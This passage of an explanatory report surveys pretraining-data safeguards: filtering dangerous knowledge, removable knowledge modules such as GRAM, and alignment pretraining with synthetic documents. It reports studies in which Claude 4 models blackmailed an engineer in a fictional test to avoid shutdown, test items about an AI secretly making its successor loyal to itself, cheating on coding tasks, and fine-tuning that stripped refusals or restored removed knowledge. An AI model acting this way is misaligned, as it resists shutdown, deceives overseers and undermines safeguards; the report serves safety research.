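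The largest model trained with tokens removed predicted medical writing only as well as an ordinary model trained on unfiltered text with one seven-thousandth of the computing, a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown". With document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. Both figures grew with model size, which suggests that filtering doesn't lose its effect as models get larger, at least within this range.

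An attacker would probably fine-tune the finished model on medical text rather than repeat pretraining, so the 7,000-fold figure doesn't measure how hard an attack would be. Filtering had a much smaller advantage against fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford compared it with a leading method of unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Restoring the largest model's medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, 3 times as many after masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. With every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining to regain the knowledge, but unlearning weakened faster as models grew.

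Filtering may leave a model too ignorant of a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Earlier studies of toxic language gave some reason for this worry, because models trained on less of it were sometimes easier to push into producing it. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with tokens removed refused new health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing more of the harmless ones. The model trained with documents removed refused harmless questions almost as often as health questions.

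They think the model learns to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't, which is easier than judging whether a sentence is toxic. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that a filter can remove the small number of documents that contain a precise scientific fact, but that a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere because it requires no special facts.

Medicine is easier to filter out than the weapons knowledge it stands in for, because it is a large subject with a distinctive vocabulary and the researchers wanted to remove all of it. A developer worried about weapons would want to remove a much narrower set of facts and keep closely related vaccine research.

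### When a model can work out what is missing

After a filter removes dangerous documents, the remaining data may still contain most of what a model needs to learn the same material. The clearest evidence comes from models trained on DNA instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, one such model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants to prevent anyone from using it to design such viruses. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), Wei, Che and colleagues, including researchers from Scale AI and Princeton University, tested how well this worked on the version with 7 billion weights.

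They first fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the excluded viruses and tested how well it predicted the DNA of a related species they had held back. Within 50 steps, it predicted the held-back species about as well as the harmless DNA in its original training data. This took 0.72 hours on a single chip. More distant relatives were harder to predict. When the researchers held back a whole genus (a group of related species), 1,000 steps of fine-tuning reduced prediction error by about 20% in one virus family, but the model still did worse than on harmless DNA. In another family, even 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

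They also measured how well Evo 2 predicted the effects of mutations on human viruses. The score was the correlation between its predictions and laboratory results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking. Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps, or about 29 chip-hours, raised the score from 0.034 to 0.164. But even without fine-tuning, the researchers could use a simple statistical tool to extract predictions from the model's internal activity that were about as good as those from ESM 2, a model whose developers hadn't filtered out these viruses. ESM 2 works on proteins and has a different design, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Evo 2 learned something about viruses from other forms of life.

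Wei, Siegel and Henderson point out in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that a correlation of around 0.2 is far too low for reliable misuse of Evo 2. But the result does show that a low score on a model's ordinary output is poor evidence that the model is ignorant of the dangerous material. Evo 2's developers had reported such a score as a sign that their filter worked.

OpenAI had a disappointing result with a much larger language model, the open-weight gpt-oss. The company reused its existing filters for CBRN material and roughly halved several sets of biology data. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved the biology data. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology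 as o4-mini.

This is weaker evidence against filtering than it first appears. If a thousand documents explain a laboratory technique, halving them leaves five hundred, which is plenty to learn from. The two models may also have differed in other ways. Wallace and colleagues saw a modest upside, since an attacker may not gain much by adding more biology data if it makes so little difference. The result still shows developers that reducing the amount of biology data is no substitute for removing the relevant part.

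### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Hacking is harder to filter than biology because it overlaps with ordinary programming. Someone who can read a large program and find its bugs already has some of the skills needed to break into it. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability."

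Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. The company didn't repeat pretraining on cleaned data. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot noticed hacking ability rising steadily as it trained the model further. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general midtraining data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

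Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which a model has to exploit real, recently disclosed software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

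The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Most of the gain in hacking seems to have come from better programming ability, which Moonshot did not want to lose.

Moonshot can fairly say that the filter kept Kimi from setting a new record for open models on this test, since Kimi came second to DeepSeek's model and would have beaten it without the filter. But the filter didn't make the model ignorant of hacking. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November, which would give anyone with the hardware to run them a much better hacking tool than Kimi K3. Still, few companies have trained such a large model with and without a filter and published both scores.

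### Why Anthropic chose other safeguards

Filtering looked promising in Anthropic's experiment, but the company decided not to rely on it as a safeguard against chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic (and is not the Wei who led the DNA study), explained the decision on X.

Wei granted that filtering has an advantage other safeguards lack, because nobody can extract what a model never learned, even with a clever prompt or stolen weights. But when Anthropic removed only material directly about weapons, its models became only slightly less capable in these areas. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought that making a model truly unhelpful would probably require removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, which would make it much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own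 research with search tools. Anthropic had tried filtering what the tools return, but this didn't give it enough assurance.

The company prefers Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It can update these when someone finds a way around them, whereas the effects of a mistake in a pretraining filter stay in the model until the next full training run.

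Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but wanted more evidence. Wei had given no figures. O'Brien asked whether Anthropic had filtered the data with a simple keyword list or in several steps, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless biology. In his own project, adding general biology had prevented most of the damage to the model's legitimate knowledge. He also asked whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical work, and whether Anthropic had run the broader experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

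Their evidence conflicts less than their conclusions do. Anthropic's published experiment found a drop of 2.9 percentage points, which fits Wei's description of a small effect. O'Brien's filters worked better, but they removed far more than material directly about weapons, and his models were small enough that a college-level knowledge of biology counted as a success. Nobody has published a test of a strong filter on a frontier model, partly because such a training run is expensive. Wei's claim that a filter would have to remove a great deal of science is plausible for the most capable models, which can combine facts from different fields. Without figures from Anthropic, outsiders can't tell how much science a developer would lose.

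O'Brien also proposed a way around the trade-off. A developer could pretrain a model on filtered data, then make a copy and train it on the removed material. More than 99% of users would get the filtered model, and only registered users, such as biologists, could use the other. Other researchers hope to do this with a single model by confining the knowledge to a part that the developer can switch off. O'Brien's approach needs no new technique, but the developer has to maintain two models and decide who qualifies for the second.

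### Open-weight models and closed models

The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models, because their other safeguards are easy to remove. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to refuse almost no unsafe requests, without reducing its general ability. If a model's training data has been filtered, an attacker also has to restore the missing knowledge, and experiments on small language models suggest that this takes suitable text and some expertise. Filtering would deter a casual misuser more than a well-funded group.

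Search tools weaken the filter on open models too, because anyone can connect one. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because a person could have found the same information with a search engine and no model. That is true of a single fact on a single page, but it is less convincing for a capable model that can search hundreds of papers, work out which ones agree and explain them to a beginner. The experiment couldn't measure this kind of help, because their small models hadn't been trained to follow instructions or work as agents.

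The developer of a closed model controls the search tool and can watch how people use it, ban those who misuse it and keep the model's refusals in place. Filtering then serves mainly as a backup in case a user gets past the screening or someone steals the weights. The developer has to weigh that benefit against the harm to every legitimate scientist among its customers, so Anthropic's decision makes more sense for Claude than it would for an open-weight model of similar ability.

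Closed developers can also benefit from the filter's main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still understand documents in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest giving trusted users access to a database of the removed material. A virologist could then get help with a restricted paper from the same model everyone else uses, and the developer could withdraw the access later.

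## Can dangerous knowledge be confined to a part of the model that can be switched off?

A virologist in a vetted laboratory and an anonymous user shouldn't get the same model. Kyle O'Brien's proposal of a second model for registered users would separate the two, but that model would also give the virologist help with hacking. To give each user only what they need, a developer has to decide subject by subject. With four sensitive subjects, each either on or off, the number of different models is

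2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2⁴ = 16

Pretraining sixteen frontier models would be far too expensive, so companies restrict access to whole models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, point out that a user then gets either every capability the model has or a model that is weaker in every area. They tried to get all sixteen versions from one training run by storing each subject in its own part of the model.

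### How gradient routing works

During training, a model predicts the next token of a document, and the training program measures the error, called the loss. The program then works out how much the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger. These numbers make up the gradient, and the program uses them to move every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

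Normally every document can change every weight, so whatever the model learns about viruses spreads through the whole network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying the gradient by a number, called a mask, that depends on the document. In simplified form:

new weight = old weight − step size × mask × gradient

Training updates a weight as usual if its mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged if its mask is 0. A developer can set the mask to 0 for most of the network whenever a document is about virology, so that only a chosen group of weights learns from it. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero, which removes much of what they learned.

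In their largest language experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed only 20 words, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons (small processing units) in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons made the model much worse at predicting ordinary web text as well as biology text, so the team repaired it with 32 steps of training on web text. They then tried to restore the biology by training on two documents. The loss on biology text stayed 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. The difference was almost as large when they left the 20 routed words out of the measurement, so the neurons had learned more about biology than those words. Training on two documents is a very weak attack, though, and the team also found that the results depended heavily on which data they routed and where.

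### Why mislabelled documents do less harm

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the technique and called their version Selective Gradient Masking. The earlier version blocked gradients partway through the calculation, which also disturbed the updates to weights that should have learned normally. The new one calculates the whole gradient first and then zeroes the part that would change the protected weights. It treats documents according to their label:

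| Document | Weights used to predict | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | All | Removable part only |
| Labelled safe | All except the removable part | All except the removable part |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |

Training on safe documents with the removable part switched off prepares the model to work without it.

When a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole model learns from it. With Selective Gradient Masking, much of what the model learns from a missed document still goes to the removable part, because the labelled documents have already made that part good at predicting text on the subject. The removable part then helps predict the missed document too, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct. Cloud and colleagues called this absorption.

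To measure it, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for the dangerous subject. They withheld the labels from a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the removable part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

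A filter with the same gap would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

Another experiment used English Wikipedia and a real classifier that assigned each article one topic. The team wanted to remove biology, but articles filed under medicine or chemistry can contain it too. They compared their method with two filters, one that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At the same level of general knowledge, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model. But it needed about 5% more computing to reach the same general performance.

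Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology articles, the same as after strict filtering. It took 85 million tokens after narrower filtering, and only 13 million after a leading unlearning method was applied to a trained model. But the model had just 254 million weights, and the biology on Wikipedia is much broader than knowledge of weapons.

### One module for each subject

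Selective Gradient Masking gives a developer two versions of a model, one with the removable part and one without. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, extends the idea to several subjects. The software company AE Studio developed GRAM with Anthropic and published the results in July 2026.

Most language models are stacks of layers, and each layer contains a block of neurons that processes one token at a time. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds a small module of extra neurons beside it for each sensitive subject. The layer adds up their outputs:

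output = core(input) + m₁ × module₁(input) + … + m₄ × module₄(input)

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. In the main experiment, each layer had 6,400 neurons in its core and 640 in each module. Roland and colleagues also tried values between 0 and 1, and the model's performance on a subject rose smoothly as they increased m for that subject's module.

When training reaches a batch of virology papers, the model uses both the core and the virology module to make predictions. Training always updates the module on these papers, but it updates the general weights, which include the core and everything else the subjects share, only some of the time. The team set the probability of updating the general weights to 0.3 for an experiment on children's stories and 0.5 for one on scientific papers and code. The model does worse overall if the general weights are never updated on specialised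 text, but if they always are, they also come to store the subject, and deleting the module removes much less of it.

Training on ordinary text always updates the general weights. The program also switches on a random module for half of these batches in the story experiment and a fifth in the other. Without this step, the model did worse on general text whenever a module was on. When the program switched on a module for every batch, the general weights came to depend on the modules, and the model did worse without them.

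The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights. The training data was 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and papers, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. The code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language, stood in for a specialised or private codebase.

### How GRAM compares with filtering and unlearning

Roland and colleagues report their results as a compute ratio. They find the point in an ordinary model's training at which it predicted a subject as well as the model being tested, then divide the compute used up to that point by the compute used for the whole run. A ratio of 1 means the tested model predicts the subject as well as the finished ordinary model, and 0.5 means it does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

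They give the fullest figures for the stories, where they removed topics such as alien encounters. In the table, "adapters" are small sets of weights that they added to a filtered model and then trained on each topic. "Unlearning" refers to MaxEnt, a method that makes a finished model's predictions on a topic as uncertain as possible.

| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
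|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Most words in a story about aliens could appear in any story, so a model that lacks the topic can still reach a ratio of 0.77. The filtered models, which never saw the removed topics, scored about the same. When the team gave GRAM the start of a story about a strange noise outside a boy's home, it continued with a small alien if the alien module was on and with tiny robots if the module was off.

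GRAM also performed about as well as filtering on the four real subjects. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM needed one. Fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge that unlearning had removed, but much less in the GRAM and filtered models.

The team then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and kept only the virology module. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. As size increased, models without a subject fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size, and fine-tuning recovered less of the difference.

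The second result is partly due to the test's design. The attacker always had about half a million tokens of text on each subject, regardless of model size, so the attack became relatively weaker as the models and their training data grew. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with about 300 million tokens. Roland and colleagues say that an attacker with much more data or computing power should expect to recover part of the knowledge. They also note that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

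Adapters are GRAM's closest competitor. A developer can pretrain on filtered data as usual and add an adapter for each subject later, which is simpler than changing pretraining. On the real subjects, adapters did about as well as GRAM when used one at a time. With all four on, the adapters interfered with one another and performance fell in every subject. GRAM's virology performance stayed the same with all four modules on, although the model had never trained that way. A single GRAM training run can therefore supply all sixteen combinations of modules, but the team doesn't yet know why GRAM combines subjects better than adapters do.

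### What the experiments leave open

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. The company hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion weights, and Roland and colleagues expect that adding the method to a frontier lab's training system would take significant work.

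All the results measure how well a model predicts text. Nobody tested whether a model with its virology module deleted could still help someone plan an experiment. The Evo 2 study found useful information about viruses in a model whose ordinary output had scored badly, so practical tests matter here too.

The team also doesn't know how GRAM interacts with post-training, which could strengthen or weaken the separation. Post-training examples cover many subjects, and if some contain virology, the general weights may learn it unless the developer routes those examples too.

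Roland and colleagues accept that there may be no way to separate subjects that overlap heavily, as vaccine and weapons research do. Their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers on security, networks and operating systems, while ordinary code stayed in the general data. The experiment therefore didn't test the hardest case, separating hacking from programming, which Moonshot had trouble doing with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

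### Working out or looking up the missing knowledge

When Roland and colleagues posted their work on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning and work out missing knowledge for themselves. They replied that the same question applies to filtering, and that the developer of a closed model can monitor what users put in the prompt. Having a model read millions of tokens of virology also costs the attacker more than asking one that can already answer.

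That is a reasonable defense of GRAM for closed models, as long as the monitoring works. It helps less when the model can infer the answer from general knowledge it was meant to keep. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan saw this happen with simple facts in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026). They trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own combination of removable neurons. Switching off an article's neurons removed most facts that appeared nowhere else. The model could still predict some of them, and so could a model retrained without the article, because other articles contained enough clues. Frontier models are much better at this kind of inference.

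For an open-weight model, the developer would delete the sensitive modules before releasing the weights. In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned the work as a possibly promising way to make such models safer. But users could still supply the missing material themselves, as they could with filtering.

### What a lab would have to do

A lab would have to choose the sensitive subjects before pretraining and label its documents accordingly. Roland and colleagues could mostly label data by its source, such as an archive of biomedical papers. A frontier lab would also have to find virology scattered across trillions of tokens of web text, which requires the same kind of classifier that filtering uses.

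GRAM handles missing labels better than filtering or adapters do. When the team removed the labels from half the data, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both other methods. This is probably GRAM's most useful advantage, since no lab can label everything. However, the team removed labels at random, while a real classifier is more likely to miss a particular kind of document, such as one that avoids the usual technical terms. The module may not absorb documents that differ from its labelled examples. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind as a question for future work.

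The lab also has to decide who gets each module. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), by Evžen Wybitul, proposes different checks for different kinds of knowledge. Anyone could ask about basic biology, but users would need to prove their identity to ask about gene-editing protocols and have a biosafety certificate to ask about viral surface proteins. His system identifies the subject of each request and checks whether the user has permission. With modules, a lab could set the permissions once for each account, and rephrasing a question wouldn't switch on a module the account can't use.

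A certificate is evidence of someone's training but little evidence of their intentions, and a module gives defenders and attackers the same knowledge. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) therefore calls for research into limiting some users to defensive cybersecurity functions, which would require more than controlling access to the subject. The lab would still have to monitor verified users and protect their accounts from theft. It would also have to guard the complete model more carefully than a filtered one, because anyone who stole the weights with every module in place would get all four subjects.

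## Can the choice of training data make a model better behaved?

Filtering and GRAM change the knowledge a model has, but they don't determine how it uses what remains. A model that can write software will probably also learn how to disable the software that monitors it, and its developer wants it not to do so. Developers mostly train this kind of restraint in post-training. Some researchers want to start during pretraining, by adding documents in which AI systems behave well. This method, called alignment pretraining, has worked well on small models in multiple-choice tests. Results on larger models are mixed, although Anthropic uses a version of the method in its products.

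### Can stories about hostile AI make a model hostile?

If a prompt introduces the speaker as an AI, a pretrained model predicts what an AI would do. Its training data contains many depictions of AIs behaving badly, from stories about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to research papers about AI systems that deceive their developers. According to the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, a model trained on such text learns to predict bad behaviour from AIs, and then behaves that way when a prompt identifies it as an AI.

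*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits in a model that had not yet gone through post-training. The researchers could also steer the finished model with the same patterns. This suggests that traits form early, which partly supports the idea that the choice of training data can make a model better behaved. The paper does not show which documents produce the traits.

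A direct test is to train several models on data that differs only in its text about AI. If removing that text or adding more hostile examples did not change behaviour, that would count against the hypothesis. Any difference in behaviour would matter much less if it disappeared after post-training or showed up only in tests that resemble the added text.

### Labelling bad text instead of removing it

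An earlier attempt to shape behaviour in pretraining targeted undesirable text in general, such as offensive comments, personal information and poor code. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared five training methods on three tasks. The best was conditional training, in which a separate model scores text by how well it fits human preferences, and the language model learns to predict text given its score. Users can then ask the model for high-scoring text.

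*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) recommends a pretraining method that keeps bad text in the training data. The method satisfied human preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback, and the model did equally well on other tasks.

### How Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to how an AI acts when it could deceive people or gain power. They compared models with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on another 50 billion. For one model, they used a keyword list to remove most text about AI, along with negative depictions of other intelligent non-human beings. The list flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of other documents.

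Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 questions used to measure behaviour, working from articles, podcast transcripts and a textbook on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers a good and a bad action. The bad action would help an AI gain resources, avoid shutdown or pursue some other aim of its own. In one example, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The misalignment rate is how often a model picks the bad action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt.

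For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, other language models wrote thousands of documents, such as news stories, research papers and film plots, about an AI in a similar situation. The AI behaves well in one set of documents and badly in the other, and the documents explain why it rejected the alternative. The team added each set to a different model's ordinary training data, where it made up about 1% of the tokens. It had none written for the 1,503 textbook questions, to test whether any effect extended to new situations.

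| Text about AI in the training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% | 9% |

For the last column, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Without that description, the model with good examples chose the bad action 13% of the time and the ordinary model 35%.

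Ordinary text about AI seems to make a model behave worse on this test, since removing it lowered the rate by 14 percentage points. Adding good examples helped much more. The bad examples had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model that had seen them did better than the ordinary one, which a simple version of the hypothesis wouldn't predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour early on may make it easier to train out of a model.

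The ordinary model is also a weak baseline. The team ran the same test on OLMo 2, a model of similar size from the Allen Institute, and it scored 8% without any of these documents. The two models differ in many ways, but conventional training can evidently produce a similar score.

Training on the good examples lowered the model's average score on seven tests of general ability from 49% to 45%. The largest drops were in easy science questions and physical common sense. The team trained each version only once, so some of this could be chance.

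Tice and colleagues also checked whether later fine-tuning would undo the improvement. Training on Python code and multiple-choice questions didn't. But when they fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, all the models began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. Other researchers had already seen this effect, called emergent misalignment, and the good examples didn't prevent it.

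### When to add the documents

Developers may be able to use the method without repeating pretraining. When Tice and colleagues added good examples only in midtraining, using about a tenth as much synthetic text, the misalignment rate was 6% before post-training and 14% after. A short extra stage after midtraining, with the same amount of synthetic text, gave rates of 1% before post-training and 9% after, about the same final result as adding the documents throughout. Both late versions averaged 47% on the general tests.

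Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a bigger advantage in starting early. They added short first-person comments to about 10% of pretraining documents. In these comments, the future assistant reacts to the preceding text according to a written set of values. A model with 3 billion weights trained on these comments from the beginning followed the values better and chose fewer harmful actions in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Adding the comments only in midtraining didn't help with the dilemmas, but it did make the model better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals).

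On the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points in a smaller model and 19 in the larger one, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The studies also used different documents and tests. Training on the documents late may be enough when the test questions closely resemble them, as they did in the study by Tice and colleagues.

### What happened in larger models

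Korbak later joined a test at OpenAI, which was published as *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* in March 2026. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on the good documents from Tice and colleagues and another copy on the bad ones. They then trained both to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. The copy trained on the good documents did best on the original multiple-choice questions, but the differences were smaller.

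In more realistic conversations, the two copies mostly behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores didn't differ significantly. These results are evidence against the idea that a model simply copies the AIs it reads about. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make a model more familiar with the concept of misalignment, which later training can build on. It also noted that it had used only about 340 million tokens of one kind of document.

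Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop the Claude 4 models from blackmailing an engineer in a fictional test, which the models sometimes did to avoid being shut down. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers concluded that the model was falling back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

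In one study, researchers trained an experimental model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has applied the study's techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

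Opus 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in these tests, but this can't be attributed to the documents alone, because Anthropic also improved its example conversations and made its reinforcement learning more varied. Training on conversations in which the assistant simply behaved well reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, while conversations in which it also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%.

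Google DeepMind found the method difficult to use. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, its researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about a Gemini with good character. The documents improved results on most of their safety tests, but only after many weeks of failed attempts, which often damaged the model's general abilities. Training on example conversations improved results on all the safety tests and was easier to get right.

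Reinforcement learning is another alternative. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on realistic scenarios improved behaviour across dozens of tests, including on subjects the training did not cover. A lab therefore has to ask whether the documents add enough to the methods it already uses.

### Does the model only learn what to say?

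Training documents can teach a model that a good AI is honest without making the model more honest. In Google DeepMind's early attempts, the model could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured the gap with models of up to 110 billion weights. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and midtrained a model on documents about dispatchers who follow a fairness charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

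The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning after changing 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite training on 190 million tokens of documents about it. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a lab that only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

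This is a serious problem for the method, because real post-training data is bound to contain some examples that reward the wrong thing. However, the task was artificial, and Baines and colleagues, who used public techniques, expect that frontier labs have better ones.

The tests in Tice and colleagues' study asked models to choose between two written options, so they can't show whether the models would act well. The team says its models were too small for realistic work as agents. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining* also suspected that much of the effect came from the close match between the documents and the questions. The low score on textbook questions partly answers this concern, but Claude wrote those questions in the same format and on similar subjects.

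Stories about good AIs in other settings worked much less well. The researchers replied that these stories contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how an AI should behave. The stories differed from the main documents in both setting and amount of direct description, so either difference could explain the result.

Another commenter thought the method would hide early signs of misalignment without removing the main danger, because a capable AI with its own goals would have a reason to seek power whatever it had read. Tice and colleagues don't claim that their method alone makes a system safe. They hope that a model that starts post-training with good tendencies is less likely to acquire a bad goal and conceal it, but they haven't tested this.

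### Knowledge of AI risk and trust in the developer

Removing text about AI from the training data could leave a model ignorant of why people worry about AI. A commenter on LessWrong argued that such a model would be worse at recognising its own mistakes, for example when its training rewards cheating. One of the researchers agreed that filtering could make models less useful for safety research and for advising policymakers, and said the team didn't expect to recommend filtering. Developers who add good examples have little reason to filter as well, because the misalignment rate after post-training was 9% with ordinary text about AI left in and 7% with most of it removed.

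*Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that capable models will recognise the added documents as fabricated and come to mistrust the people who made them. A reply recommends telling the model that the documents are synthetic. It cites a 2025 study in which the reliability of a document's source made little difference to how well such training worked, but concedes that future models may respond differently.

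### Who chooses the values?

The same method can also teach a model values that are more controversial than not deceiving its developers. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), researchers used synthetic documents to make Meta's Llama 3.1 8B more compassionate towards animals. Some users would welcome this and others would object, but users couldn't easily tell from an ordinary conversation that someone had added it. Tice and colleagues leave open which values developers should choose, and acknowledge that bad actors could use such techniques too.

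The company that develops a commercial model decides what counts as good behaviour. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reported that Anthropic released an updated constitution in January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic describes the document as the final authority on its vision for Claude and promises to be open about how Claude's behaviour departs from that vision. Outsiders can therefore dispute the values Anthropic intends, but they would need to see the training documents to know what else the model might learn from them.

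A few sample documents wouldn't be enough for a reader to find a harmful pattern in training data. Google DeepMind once wrote example conversations to teach Gemini when to ask for clarification. Each looked reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The EU's public summary names the models that generated synthetic data, which doesn't help a reader find a pattern like this.

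More useful disclosure would include the instructions for writing the documents, all of the documents, and the amount added at each stage. Tice and colleagues published their models, documents and tests, and the project behind *Document tuning instills durable animal compassion in LLMs* released its test, models and training data. A company that wants to keep its documents secret could show them to an auditor instead. The auditor would also need to compare the model's actions with those of a version trained without the documents, since a model may endorse values it doesn't act on.

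## What should a lab have to show before it trains a new model or uses one internally?

A lab can't be sure how a model will turn out, even if it chooses the training data carefully. Before training, it can still show that it is ready for a more capable model, and before its employees use the model, it can show test results. Labs set their own rules for these decisions in safety frameworks, but most of the requirements take effect only once a model exists, and some only when the lab wants to release it.

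### How a safety framework works

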